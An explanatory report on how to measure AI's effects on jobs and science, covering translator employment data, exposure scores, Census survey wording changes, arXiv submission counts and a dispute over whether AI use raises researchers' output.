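# Measurable Indicators of AI's Effects on Science, Employment and Geopolitical Standing

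## What makes a figure evidence of AI's effects?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which until recently needed human judgement, such as writing, translating, programming and parts of scientific research. Economists, statisticians and governments want to know how much it is changing scientific progress, work and the relative power of countries. They cannot measure these changes directly, so they rely on figures that journals, employers and statistical offices routinely produce, such as counts of published papers or payroll records.

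An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly in the same way and use as evidence about something they do not measure directly. Body temperature is a good indicator of infection, but a hard run also raises it, so doctors need to consider other causes. Indicators of AI's effects need the same check. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) to the general public, on 30 November 2022, when economies were still adjusting to the pandemic and central banks were raising interest rates. A change in a data series around that date could therefore have several causes.

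### From capability to outcome

AI affects the world in four steps: capability, adoption, changed tasks and outcomes. Capability is what AI systems can do under test conditions. Adoption is how many people or firms use them, how often and for what. Tasks change when workers spend their hours differently. Outcomes are changes outside AI itself, such as fewer jobs or lower pay. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a similar sequence, from methods to products to early use to adaptation, and notes a "big gap" between models and products.

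Translators are a useful example to follow through this chain because machines have competed with them for two decades and several people have measured the effects. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, dates the start of modern machine translation to Google Translate's launch in 2006 and its release as a phone app in 2010. Chatbots now also translate.

John Zimmerman, whose Open Knowledge Association has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI's help, studied 119 articles in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, and between 5 and 6% of the errors altered the meaning, according to Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish press report. These results fit opposite forecasts about jobs, because the demand for translators also depends on how the text will be used. A firm translating an internal memo may accept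 the raw output, and Zimmerman thinks it often should, but he concludes that somebody must check the text for an encyclopaedia. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that rates AI on nine scales of human ability, says its indicators show where AI could technically perform key tasks and do not predict whether it will replace workers.

Nearly all translators seem to have adopted AI, at least in China. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"; 樊, 2026) reported a talk by Peng Tianyang, dean of a graduate translation school in Beijing, who drew on a 2026 report about the Chinese translation industry. That report found that 99.1% of professional translators work together with machines. The figure does not measure how much work they have lost, since a translator who looks up the odd term could count as much as one who spends all day correcting machine drafts. The trillion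 words a month that Google Translate handles do not measure it either, since many are words nobody would have paid a person to translate.

In other occupations, adoption trails capability. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) combines chatbot conversations with tests of AI agents on scenarios from a catalogue of occupational tasks, and finds that adoption rates are lower than the rates at which agents complete the tasks correctly. One reason, according to *The Iceberg Index* (2025), is that a model that does well on tests may not reshape work until firms build it into tools and change their routines around it.

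Translators' central task has changed. Many agencies that used to pay people to translate subtitles from scratch now pay them to correct a machine's version, which is called post-editing. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a newsletter of June 2026, a Czech subtitler recalls that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made the switch. He would have to get through more than three times as many minutes to earn the same, and a colleague in Taiwan finds thorough checking harder than translating. According to Peng, post-editing makes up about 40% of translation tasks in China, and nearly 30% more are done entirely by machine.

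Whether translators appear to be doing well or badly depends on the figure used. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* reports 73,900 jobs in 2025 and projects slow growth to 75,400 in 2035. The Financial Times newsletter reports that translators' share of all US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and that their typical wage is consistently below the national average for the first time. For China, Peng reports that headcount is growing by 0.9% a year but that the industry's output fell in 2025.

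Changed tasks can lead to any of these results. Post-editing lets one person deliver more text, which cuts the need for translators if the amount of text stays the same. It also makes translation cheaper, so clients may order more. Frey notes that the revenue of the US translation industry rose from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021, though he also finds that machine translation was holding back employment in those years. Beyond translation, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found rapid take-up of chatbots and workers who reported benefits, but almost no short-run effect on wages or recorded hours. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) summarises their work as showing that the mix of tasks changed first. Exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, also guarantees neither higher productivity nor lost jobs, as *Economic Evaluations of Language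 Models* (2026) points out.

### What would have happened anyway

Measuring AI's effect on an outcome requires comparing the observed figure with the counterfactual, meaning what the figure would have been without AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, and most disputes about AI's effects are about that estimate.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States where people used Google Translate to different degrees after 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where use was higher. Frey estimates from this work that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. A headcount cannot show this loss, because nobody ever held the jobs.

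The study supports its comparison with an instrumental variable (a factor that shifts how much people use Google Translate and affects translators' jobs only through that use) and with placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where no effect should appear. Even so, its figure of 28,000 is large for an occupation of 73,900. Because the total adds up differences between places, it would also overstate the national loss if some work merely moved from high-use cities to low-use ones.

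Using an old forecast as the counterfactual shows how far the forecast missed, which is different from AI's effect. Slator, a trade publication, reported the Bureau's earlier projection that the occupation would grow from 68,200 jobs in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. A straight line between those points gives about 79,100 for 2025, roughly 5,200 more than the Bureau's actual count. But Google Translate was already a decade old when the Bureau made the projection, so the projection may already have reflected some effect of machine translation, and the forecasters could not have known about the pandemic.

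Researchers most often use difference-in-differences here, which compares the change in a group that AI affects with the change in a similar group that it does not. The numbers below are invented and represent jobs posted in a year on an imaginary website for freelancers.

| Invented figures | Year before the AI tool | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Translation jobs | 1,000 | 900 |
| Land-surveying jobs | 1,000 | 1,100 |

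Translation fell by 100, and a plain before-and-after comparison would stop there. But surveying, which the tool cannot do, rose by 100 over the same period. If translation would have risen by 100 too, its counterfactual is 1,100 and the effect of the tool is 900 − 1,100 = −200. As a formula:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

With these figures that is (900 − 1,000) − (1,100 − 1,000) = −200, twice the visible fall.

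The comparison measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have changed alike without AI, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the groups moved alike before the tool appeared, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The assumption fails if something else affects only translation, or if AI also changes the comparison group.

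Real studies follow the same steps with more groups. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than three million postings from a large freelancing platform into 116 clusters of skills. They classed 12 clusters as work that a language model could substitute for, 59 as work that it complements and 45 as unaffected. After ChatGPT's release, postings in the substitutable clusters fell by 7%. Relative to the unaffected clusters, they fell by 25%, and postings for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Most of the 25% therefore comes from growth in the unaffected clusters. If AI caused some of that growth, for example because buyers spent what they saved on copywriting on other freelancers, then 25% overstates AI's effect on the substitutable clusters.

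The result also depends on what is counted. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators with freelancers in construction design and found that translators accepted 9.0% fewer translation jobs after ChatGPT. That figure is per worker, while Teutloff and colleagues counted the jobs buyers posted, so both findings can be right. The Online Labour Observatory's *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?* reports a drop of about 10% for writing and translation together, but it compares demand only with the average before ChatGPT and has no comparison group.

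### Early figures and late ones

A leading indicator moves before the change people want to detect, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Freelance postings tend to lead because clients can stop posting jobs overnight, whereas employers reduce staff slowly, often by not replacing people who leave. The data of Teutloff and colleagues end in September 2023 and already show the fall in postings. In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the great loss of translator jobs had "not arrived", which was a fair reading for jobs, as opposed to gigs. The sequence is not entirely clear, however, because the Financial Times dates the marked drop in the number of US translators to the past five years, so some of it may predate ChatGPT.

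Demand for more timely figures has led to new public dashboards. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) opened a set in June 2026, and its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators". One dashboard uses records from the payroll company ADP to track monthly employment in occupations highly exposed to AI. A separate dashboard tracks adoption, which is sensible because adoption and employment are only loosely connected.

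Early figures usually cover less ground and are more fragile. A measurement break is a change in the rules, wording or coverage of a series that makes the values before and after it not comparable. Peng's figure for Chinese output is likely to have one. The official count leaves out technology firms that sell AI translation, so part of the fall in 2025 may be business that moved to those firms. When statisticians include them, measured output will jump even if the amount of translation hasn't changed. Teutloff and colleagues faced a smaller break because a platform renames its skill labels over time, so they built their clusters to keep the number of clusters fixed. Some series stop altogether. The Online Labour Index, a record of freelance postings used by both Teutloff and colleagues and the Financial Times, ran from 2016 until data collection ceased in 2024, according to Marianne Furr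 of the Observatory.

### Four tests for an indicator

These difficulties reduce to four tests. Does the figure measure what people say it measures? Does it arrive in time to be useful? Can anyone separate AI's part in it from other causes? Does it stay reliable once people have reasons to influence it?

Official translator statistics are weak evidence of AI's effects because they don't isolate the workers affected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts translators, who work with text, together with interpreters, who work with speech and sign. It expects video relay services to increase demand for sign-language interpreters, so the combined total could hold steady while the number of translators fell. Its wage figures exclude the self-employed, who make up 28% of the occupation and include the kind of freelancers whose rates fell with post-editing. Comparing countries is even harder. 樊 puts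 China's translation workforce at 6.867 million, over 90 times the American count, so the two figures can hardly describe the same occupation.

An indicator's timeliness depends partly on whether it leads or lags and partly on its age. The ratings in the OECD's first set of AI capability indicators date from November 2024, so a reader who treats them as current will be misled, no matter how carefully the 30 experts helped construct the scales.

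Separating AI's effects from other causes requires a comparison, which much of the evidence that reaches the public lacks. In 2025 the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, one of the best-known translation schools, announced that it would close its in-person graduate programmes in 2027, and many commentators blamed AI. They may have been right, but a comparison with similar schools in other subjects would help test that explanation. Workers' own accounts also lack a comparison. In a survey by the Swedish union DIK, cited by Realtid, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get assignments. These translators know that work is scarcer, but they are less able to tell why a particular client stopped calling.

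Influence is the hardest of the four to see from outside. Economists know it as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. An agency that sells AI translation benefits from reporting high use of AI, while a translator who charges for human work has a reason not to disclose using it. Zimmerman's error rates come from the organisation whose articles he was judging, which doesn't prove bias but is a reason to want a second study. Payroll records are less open to influence because firms keep them to pay people, but they would become more open to it if a government began to tax firms, or compensate workers, according to the number of jobs that AI had replaced.

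Data on science, employment and national power differ in how well they can meet these tests. Employment has the best data, with official statistics published every month under published rules, though the official US estimate for a single occupation, such as translation, comes out only once a year. Science has thorough records of its output, chiefly papers, patents and citations, but no comparable record of what that output is worth, which other scientists may take decades to settle. National power has no agreed unit, so an analyst who ranks countries must decide whether to count income, warships, computer chips or allies, and how much weight to give each. Two reasonable analysts can therefore put different countries first.

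## How is AI use measured, and who counts as exposed?

To look for AI's effect in payroll records, economists first need to decide which workers are exposed to it. One way is to judge what AI could do in each occupation, and another is to look at what people already use it for. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated that between 3% and 49% of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed to language models, depending on how they defined exposure.

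### Scoring what AI could do

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 written task statements. For each task, raters judged whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality. They chose between three labels:

- E0, not exposed: the model saves little time or makes the result worse.
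- E1, directly exposed: the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, halves the time.
- E2, exposed with added software: the model alone is not enough, but software that someone could build on top of it would halve the time.

The authors' preferred score, beta, combines the labels for a whole occupation:

beta = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2

If raters label three of an invented occupation's ten tasks E1, four E2 and three E0, its beta is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The half weight is a convention that represents the extra investment needed to build the software, which nobody measured. The same occupation scores 0.3 if the E2 tasks count for nothing and 0.7 if they count in full. Depending on this weight, the share of workers counted as exposed ranges from 3% to 49%, and under beta it is 19%.

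In the actual calculation, Eloundou and colleagues also gave double weight to tasks that O\*NET marks as core to an occupation rather than supplemental. In the invented occupation, beta rises to 0.62 if only the three E1 tasks are core and falls to 0.38 if only the three unexposed tasks are core.

A high exposure score does not distinguish between AI helping a worker and replacing her, because the definition of exposure covers both. The scores are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The human raters were the authors and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and they mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. Barbers received a fairly high exposure score, presumably because their paperwork counts as much as cutting hair.

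"GPTs are GPTs" also used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to rate the tasks. It agreed with the human raters on 80.8% of tasks about whether the model alone was enough (the E1 label). But both gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so raters assigning it at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for E1 and 0.59 for beta. The ratings match better when averaged over an occupation, so the scores are safer for ranking occupations than for judging a single task.

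### What people use it for

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has records of actual use. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the O\*NET task list. The company has since published updates as the Anthropic Economic Index.

O\*NET has too many task statements for Claude to choose from at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. For each conversation, Claude picked a broad branch, then narrower ones until it reached a single task. The researchers kept only tasks that appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, which protects privacy but drops rare work. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations. About 36% of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three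 quarters.

Claude also sorted the conversations by how the person was working. In two patterns, classed as automation, the user hands over a whole task or keeps pasting in error messages until the code runs. In the other three, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the user refines a draft with Claude, learns about a subject, or has finished work checked. Automation made up 43% of the conversations and augmentation 57%. Checking was the rarest of the five patterns, and nearly all of it concerned translation, so some people were apparently translating text themselves and having Claude correct it, the reverse of post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation.

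The logs don't show what people do with Claude's output after the chat, so someone who asks for a complete email and then rewrites half of it counts as automating. They also don't show who is asking. A question about diet may come from a dietitian or from someone trying to lose weight. Not knowing the user's occupation can be a large problem. In a later Anthropic survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers mostly use Claude for other things, and the index counts those conversations under other occupations.

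The first sample also excluded business customers and people who use other companies' chatbots. This affects the split between automating and assisting. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through its API, which lets a firm's own software call the model, were automating, compared with about 50% on the Claude.ai website. The 57% figure for assisting describes only individual subscribers and free users, so it does not prove that AI mostly assists people.

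Changes over time are even harder to interpret. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of Claude.ai traffic in the three months to February 2026, and took this as a sign that use was spreading across more tasks. But it also reported that coding was moving from the website to the API, so part of the drop may only reflect programmers leaving the website.

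*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a share of activity can be. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, because the site releases its full records. Between June and August 2024, the share of comparisons that involved Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4%. New models had joined the site and made up 57% of the later comparisons. With the mix of Claude models held fixed, Claude's win rate against the same opponents hardly changed.

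Anthropic's earlier reports drew on seven-day snapshots, but its June 2026 report uses continuous sampling. A single week can be unrepresentative. In the new data, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. The change in sampling may also account for differences between the June figures and older ones.

### How far the measures agree

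Anthropic has combined the two approaches in a score it calls observed exposure. A task counts towards the score if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible and Claude's logs show enough work-related use for that task. Automated use gets full weight and assisting use gets half. Anthropic then averages across an occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are within reach of a language model according to beta, while observed exposure is 33%. Part of this gap is real delay in adoption caused by legal limits or missing software, and part exists because Claude's logs don't include programmers' use of other companies' models.

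The measures agree much more on which tasks are exposed than on how exposed they are. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible account for 97% of the Claude use Anthropic observed. This is a weak test, though, because whatever people type into a chatbot is likely to resemble a task that text can help with. Better evidence comes from older scores built in other ways, such as by matching the wording of patents to that of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found that these scores and wages together explain between 60% and 72% of the variation in their own score, beta. One important disagreement is that beta shows better-paid jobs as more exposed, while an earlier score for machine learning in general did not.

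Anthropic (2026) launched a survey in April and linked it to about 9,700 users' records. Respondents' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do alone were higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical score. The respondents use Claude regularly. About 30% of them work in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women.

The choice of exposure score can change a result. Anthropic found that official projections show slightly weaker job growth in occupations with more observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. It found no such relationship for beta. Projections aren't actual outcomes, so this doesn't prove that observed exposure predicts job losses better than beta.

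Who counts as exposed also depends on the cut-off. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) ranks occupations by the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divides them into fifths. The most exposed fifth of occupations holds 38.3% of the workers in its payroll sample, and the least exposed fifth holds 6.4%. Anthropic instead compares the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no observed exposure. A clerk in a moderately exposed job could be in the exposed group in one study and left out of the comparison in the other.

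### The Census Bureau's new question

Exposure scores describe occupations, while the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey measures how many firms use AI. Since September 2023, the bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The survey covers 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups, and about 20,000 of them answered each fortnightly round in late 2025.

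Until 17 November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", intending to capture substantial uses and leave out things like drafting emails. Since then, it has asked about AI use in any business function.

| Date | AI used in | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | producing goods or services | about 10% |
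| December 2025 | any business function | about 18% |
| 3 May 2026 | any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | any business function | 22% |

If these figures are treated as one continuous series, adoption appears to rise by eight points in three months. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, calculated that the old series had grown by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, three months would have added about one point, so the change in wording probably accounts for roughly seven. The proportional jump was largest in manufacturing, at 159%, and much smaller in professional services, at 47%, as would be expected if many factories use AI in the office but not on the production line.

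One problem with the old question was that firms didn't know how to answer it. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, points out in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that it's unclear what "goods" a software firm produces. Poleg's *Firms using AI* correctly plots responses to the two wordings as separate series.

The old wording could also mislead in the other direction. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used a release of 20 November 2025 to estimate that the employment-weighted share had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". Within weeks the Bureau published figures from the new question that were nearly twice the old ones. Neither the fall nor the jump is much evidence of what firms were doing that autumn.

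Under the new wording, growth has been steady. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the national figure had reached 22% by July, up about four percentage points since December. That is faster growth than in the old series when measured in percentage points, but slower relative to its starting level.

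The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so the answers could serve as a leading indicator. A July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, compared these expectations with later answers. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were doing so by the second quarter of 2026. That one accurate forecast is encouraging, but it came in a period with few surprises.

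### Why surveys of the same economy disagree

Three American surveys gave very different figures for AI use in late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) for their jobs. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

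Three different figures for AI use can all be correct for the same economy. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, nine firms have five workers each and one has 55. Only the large firm uses AI, and 20 of its workers use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 20% of workers use it, and 55% of workers are employed at a firm that uses it. Employment in the United States is even more concentrated in large firms. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56.2% of workers.

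The Census Bureau's own data suggest that differences of this kind explain less of the disagreement between the surveys than Allen thinks. He considers them the main reason, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that the 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census and the executives. Allen lists several other possible causes. Firms that answer the Census may still think only of substantial uses, and about 10% of them answer "don't know". Senior leaders may feel pressure to report that they are using AI.

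Workers and employers may also report AI use differently, because an owner whose staff use a chatbot without telling her will say in good faith that her firm doesn't use AI. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a 2026 survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which 19% of workers said employees trying tools on their own had mostly driven adoption, and 11% credited direction from the organisation.

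Measured rates of AI use also depend on how often someone must use it to count as a user. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week, while 41% had used it at all. The 41% figure can therefore hold steady while work changes considerably, or rise because more people try a chatbot once. The Stanford lab notes that use at work has started to fall in some recent surveys.

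Estimates of AI use among small firms depend heavily on who is surveyed. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) bases its figure on 2,473 owners who had all completed a Goldman Sachs training programme for entrepreneurs. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) gives the US Chamber of Commerce's figure of 66%. The Census Bureau finds that fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees use AI. Owners who sign up for business training are probably keener on new tools than most. Even in the Goldman Sachs group, only 15% said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

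### Other countries

Comparing AI use across countries requires asking the same kind of person the same question at about the same time. The study that comes closest is *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper that the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026. Research teams in four countries asked executives at about 6,000 firms whether their firm used any AI technology. Executives said yes at 78% of firms in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the American figure is 60 percentage points above the Census Bureau's. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

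Researchers often use the OECD's index of AI hiring for a longer record across Europe. It compares the growth of AI-skilled hiring on LinkedIn with the growth of all hiring there. Bertamini and colleagues found that its median across 27 European countries rose from −4.32 in 2023 to 6.80 in 2024. Firms may have hired more AI specialists or fewer other workers, but outsiders cannot tell which because the two counts behind the index are not public. Bertamini and colleagues want publishers of such ratios to release at least the denominator.

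## Do publication counts show that AI is changing science?

The most obvious way to look for AI's effect on science is to count papers. Submissions have risen steeply at arXiv, a free online repository for preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. It covers physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report, gives 26,646 for September 2025, so most of the growth since September 2024 came in the second of those two years.

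Submissions to arXiv doubled in the eight years to 2024 and then doubled again in two. At the earlier pace of about 9.6% a year, there would have been roughly 24,700 in September 2026, about 15,600 fewer than the actual figure. That gap is a crude estimate of AI's effect. The earlier trend is a doubtful guide to what would have happened without AI, because ChatGPT was already available in its last two years. Some of the growth also comes from more people studying AI, whether or not a chatbot helped write their papers. The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years.

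### What the arXiv count measures

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Until then, moderators had used their own judgement to restrict people who submitted far more than one person could plausibly write. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports 42,152 submissions in the first month under the cap, another record. That is 4% more than in September, close to the average monthly rise over the previous year.

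Before the cap, the figure counted all manuscripts submitted to arXiv, including those it rejected. CERN Courier reports that rejection rates have climbed, and that the number of submissions held for review has climbed faster. Growth in submissions therefore overstates growth in the number of papers posted on the site.

Since the cap, the figure also depends on who uploads. According to The Insider, a paper with several authors uses up the allowance only of the person who submits it, and rejected papers count too. Someone with five papers ready in October can send two and keep three for later, or ask co-authors to send the rest, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. At two papers each, October's total required at least 21,076 submitters. The total is a poor measure of output from now on, because if it levels off in the coming months, that could mean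 researchers are writing fewer papers, postponing them or sharing out the uploading.

The cap is the latest of several rule changes that make arXiv's counts harder to compare over time. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, as The Decoder reported. Physics Today describes a new requirement that every submission have an English version. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, reports that new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author since January 2026, and that in May arXiv announced one-year bans for careless AI-written papers. These rules discourage submissions, so they can't explain the rise, but they make its true size uncertain.

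Counting errors can also produce an apparent surge. In February 2026, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit searched arXiv for papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found 1,192 for December 2025, up from 780 a year earlier. His *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) reports that a reader pointed out that the search might be dating papers by their latest revision. By date of first submission, the count rose from 815 to 855. The search had placed many older papers in the month they were last revised, which lowered the counts for past months and raised those for recent ones.

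It is also unclear how much research one paper represents. arXiv reports more "salami" papers, which split a single study into several articles and so raise the count without any additional research. Papers also have more authors than they used to, which raises counts per researcher. If two researchers who each write one paper a year start adding each other's names, both will list two papers a year without writing any more than before. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024. When they divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, output per author had fallen, even though the number of papers had risen.

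### How much of the text did AI write?

Researchers use changes in vocabulary to estimate how much AI has contributed to papers. Cunningham and colleagues compared abstracts written by people with abstracts generated by AI and picked out the 300 words that AI overused most, with "delve", "underscores" and "intricacies" at the top. They use these words only to score how strongly each field shows signs of AI writing, but others use the same kind of comparison to estimate the share of writing that involved AI.

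Suppose that "delve" appears in 10 of every 10,000 abstracts written by people and in 410 of every 10,000 written by AI, and that 90 of every 10,000 new abstracts contain it. These numbers are invented. The share of new abstracts written by AI is then:

share = (observed rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)

This gives (90 − 10) / (410 − 10), or 20%. Real studies use many words and estimate the share that best fits all of them. This doesn't require deciding whether AI wrote any particular abstract, because the calculation already accounts for people's own use of the word "delve".

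The human rate has to come from texts written before ChatGPT, so if people later start using the words themselves, the method counts their writing as AI's. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers who study AI detection put "delve" in their own papers as a joke. The AI rate depends on which model wrote the reference texts. One widely discussed detector was trained on text from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and newer models write differently. Editing AI's text or removing its best-known words also lowers the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues took their reference texts from science and engineering, so their scores are less reliable for law or history. An abstract's wording does not show whether its author used AI to write code or analyse data.

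The commonly cited estimates of AI use by field are for 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that found AI had modified 17.5% of computer science papers on arXiv and 5% of mathematics papers, and another that found AI had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts. A different estimate for computer science abstracts is as high as 35%, so estimates for one field over a similar period differ by a factor of two. The current shares are probably higher, but word lists from 2024 are a poor basis for estimating how much higher.

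### Do researchers who use AI publish more?

To link AI use to output, researchers must judge whether AI helped write each paper. These judgments are less certain than an estimate for a whole field because an abstract has only a couple of hundred words. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) attempted such judgments in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The study excluded core AI fields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the results.

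Kusumegi and colleagues counted researchers as AI adopters from their first paper whose abstract appeared to contain enough AI-written text to be flagged by a detector. They compared the number of papers adopters submitted before and after that date with the number from similar researchers who were never flagged. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. On arXiv, the gain was 43.0% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, which would make sense if AI saves the most time for people writing in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim that AI caused the gains, and they warned that productivity might affect when researchers adopt AI.

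Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this dating rule would produce a gain even if AI had no effect. In a simple example, researchers each submit one paper a month on average, sometimes none and sometimes two or three, and their habits never change. A computer flags one paper in five at random.

1. The study dates each researcher's adoption to the first month with a flagged paper.
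2. The month before adoption cannot contain a flagged paper, or adoption would have come earlier. Busy months are more likely to contain one, so a month without any tends to be a quiet month. It has 0.8 papers on average.
3. The months after adoption can contain any number of flagged papers, so they average the usual one.
4. The study divides one by 0.8 and finds a gain of 25%, although nobody has changed anything.

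If papers arrive at random around a steady average, the false gain depends only on *p*, the share of papers that the computer flags:

false gain = 1 / (1 − *p*) − 1

Comparing adopters with researchers who never receive a flag does not remove this distortion. Never-flagged researchers have only flag-free months, so their output looks equally low throughout and shows no jump. The month of adoption is distorted upward, averaging 1.9 papers in the example, because a researcher with more papers that month has more chances of a flag. The original chart left that month out, and when Renault and colleagues put it back, output spiked there.

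They confirmed the problem in 1,000 simulations of 100,000 researchers on whom AI had no effect. The standard statistical test showed a gain in 99.8% of the simulations. When they assigned adoption dates at random instead, it showed one in 4.9%, close to the 5% false-positive rate expected of a test at the 5% level. They then rebuilt the arXiv study and replaced the AI detector with signs that had nothing to do with AI. The table converts their results from logarithms into percentages.

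| What counted as a sign of AI use | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| The rebuilt AI detector | 43% |
| A common word ("data", "paper" or "find") | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The AI detector, on papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |

Checking abstracts for the word "paper" detected an apparent productivity boost about as well as the AI detector did. The formula also makes the differences between groups doubtful, because if the detector flags researchers in Asia more often, they will show a larger gain even if AI helps nobody.

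Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the distortion is real but too small to explain their findings. They pointed out that if AI did lead researchers to write more, random flags would often fall in the busier months that followed and so partly reproduce the true gain. A placebo that matches the original result therefore doesn't prove that AI has no effect. That is fair, but Renault and colleagues had claimed only that the design could not show whether AI had an effect.

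The reply's new estimates are more informative. In one test, Kusumegi and colleagues flagged 14.7% of papers at random, the same share that the detector flags at its usual threshold. Researchers flagged by the detector still had about 13% more output than random flags alone would produce. In another test, they identified adopters from 2023 papers and compared these researchers' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output was 17.3% higher, or 25.1% higher with a stricter threshold, and the same calculation on data from before ChatGPT gave roughly zero. The second test avoids the dating problem but has no comparison group, so its estimates include any general rise in submissions.

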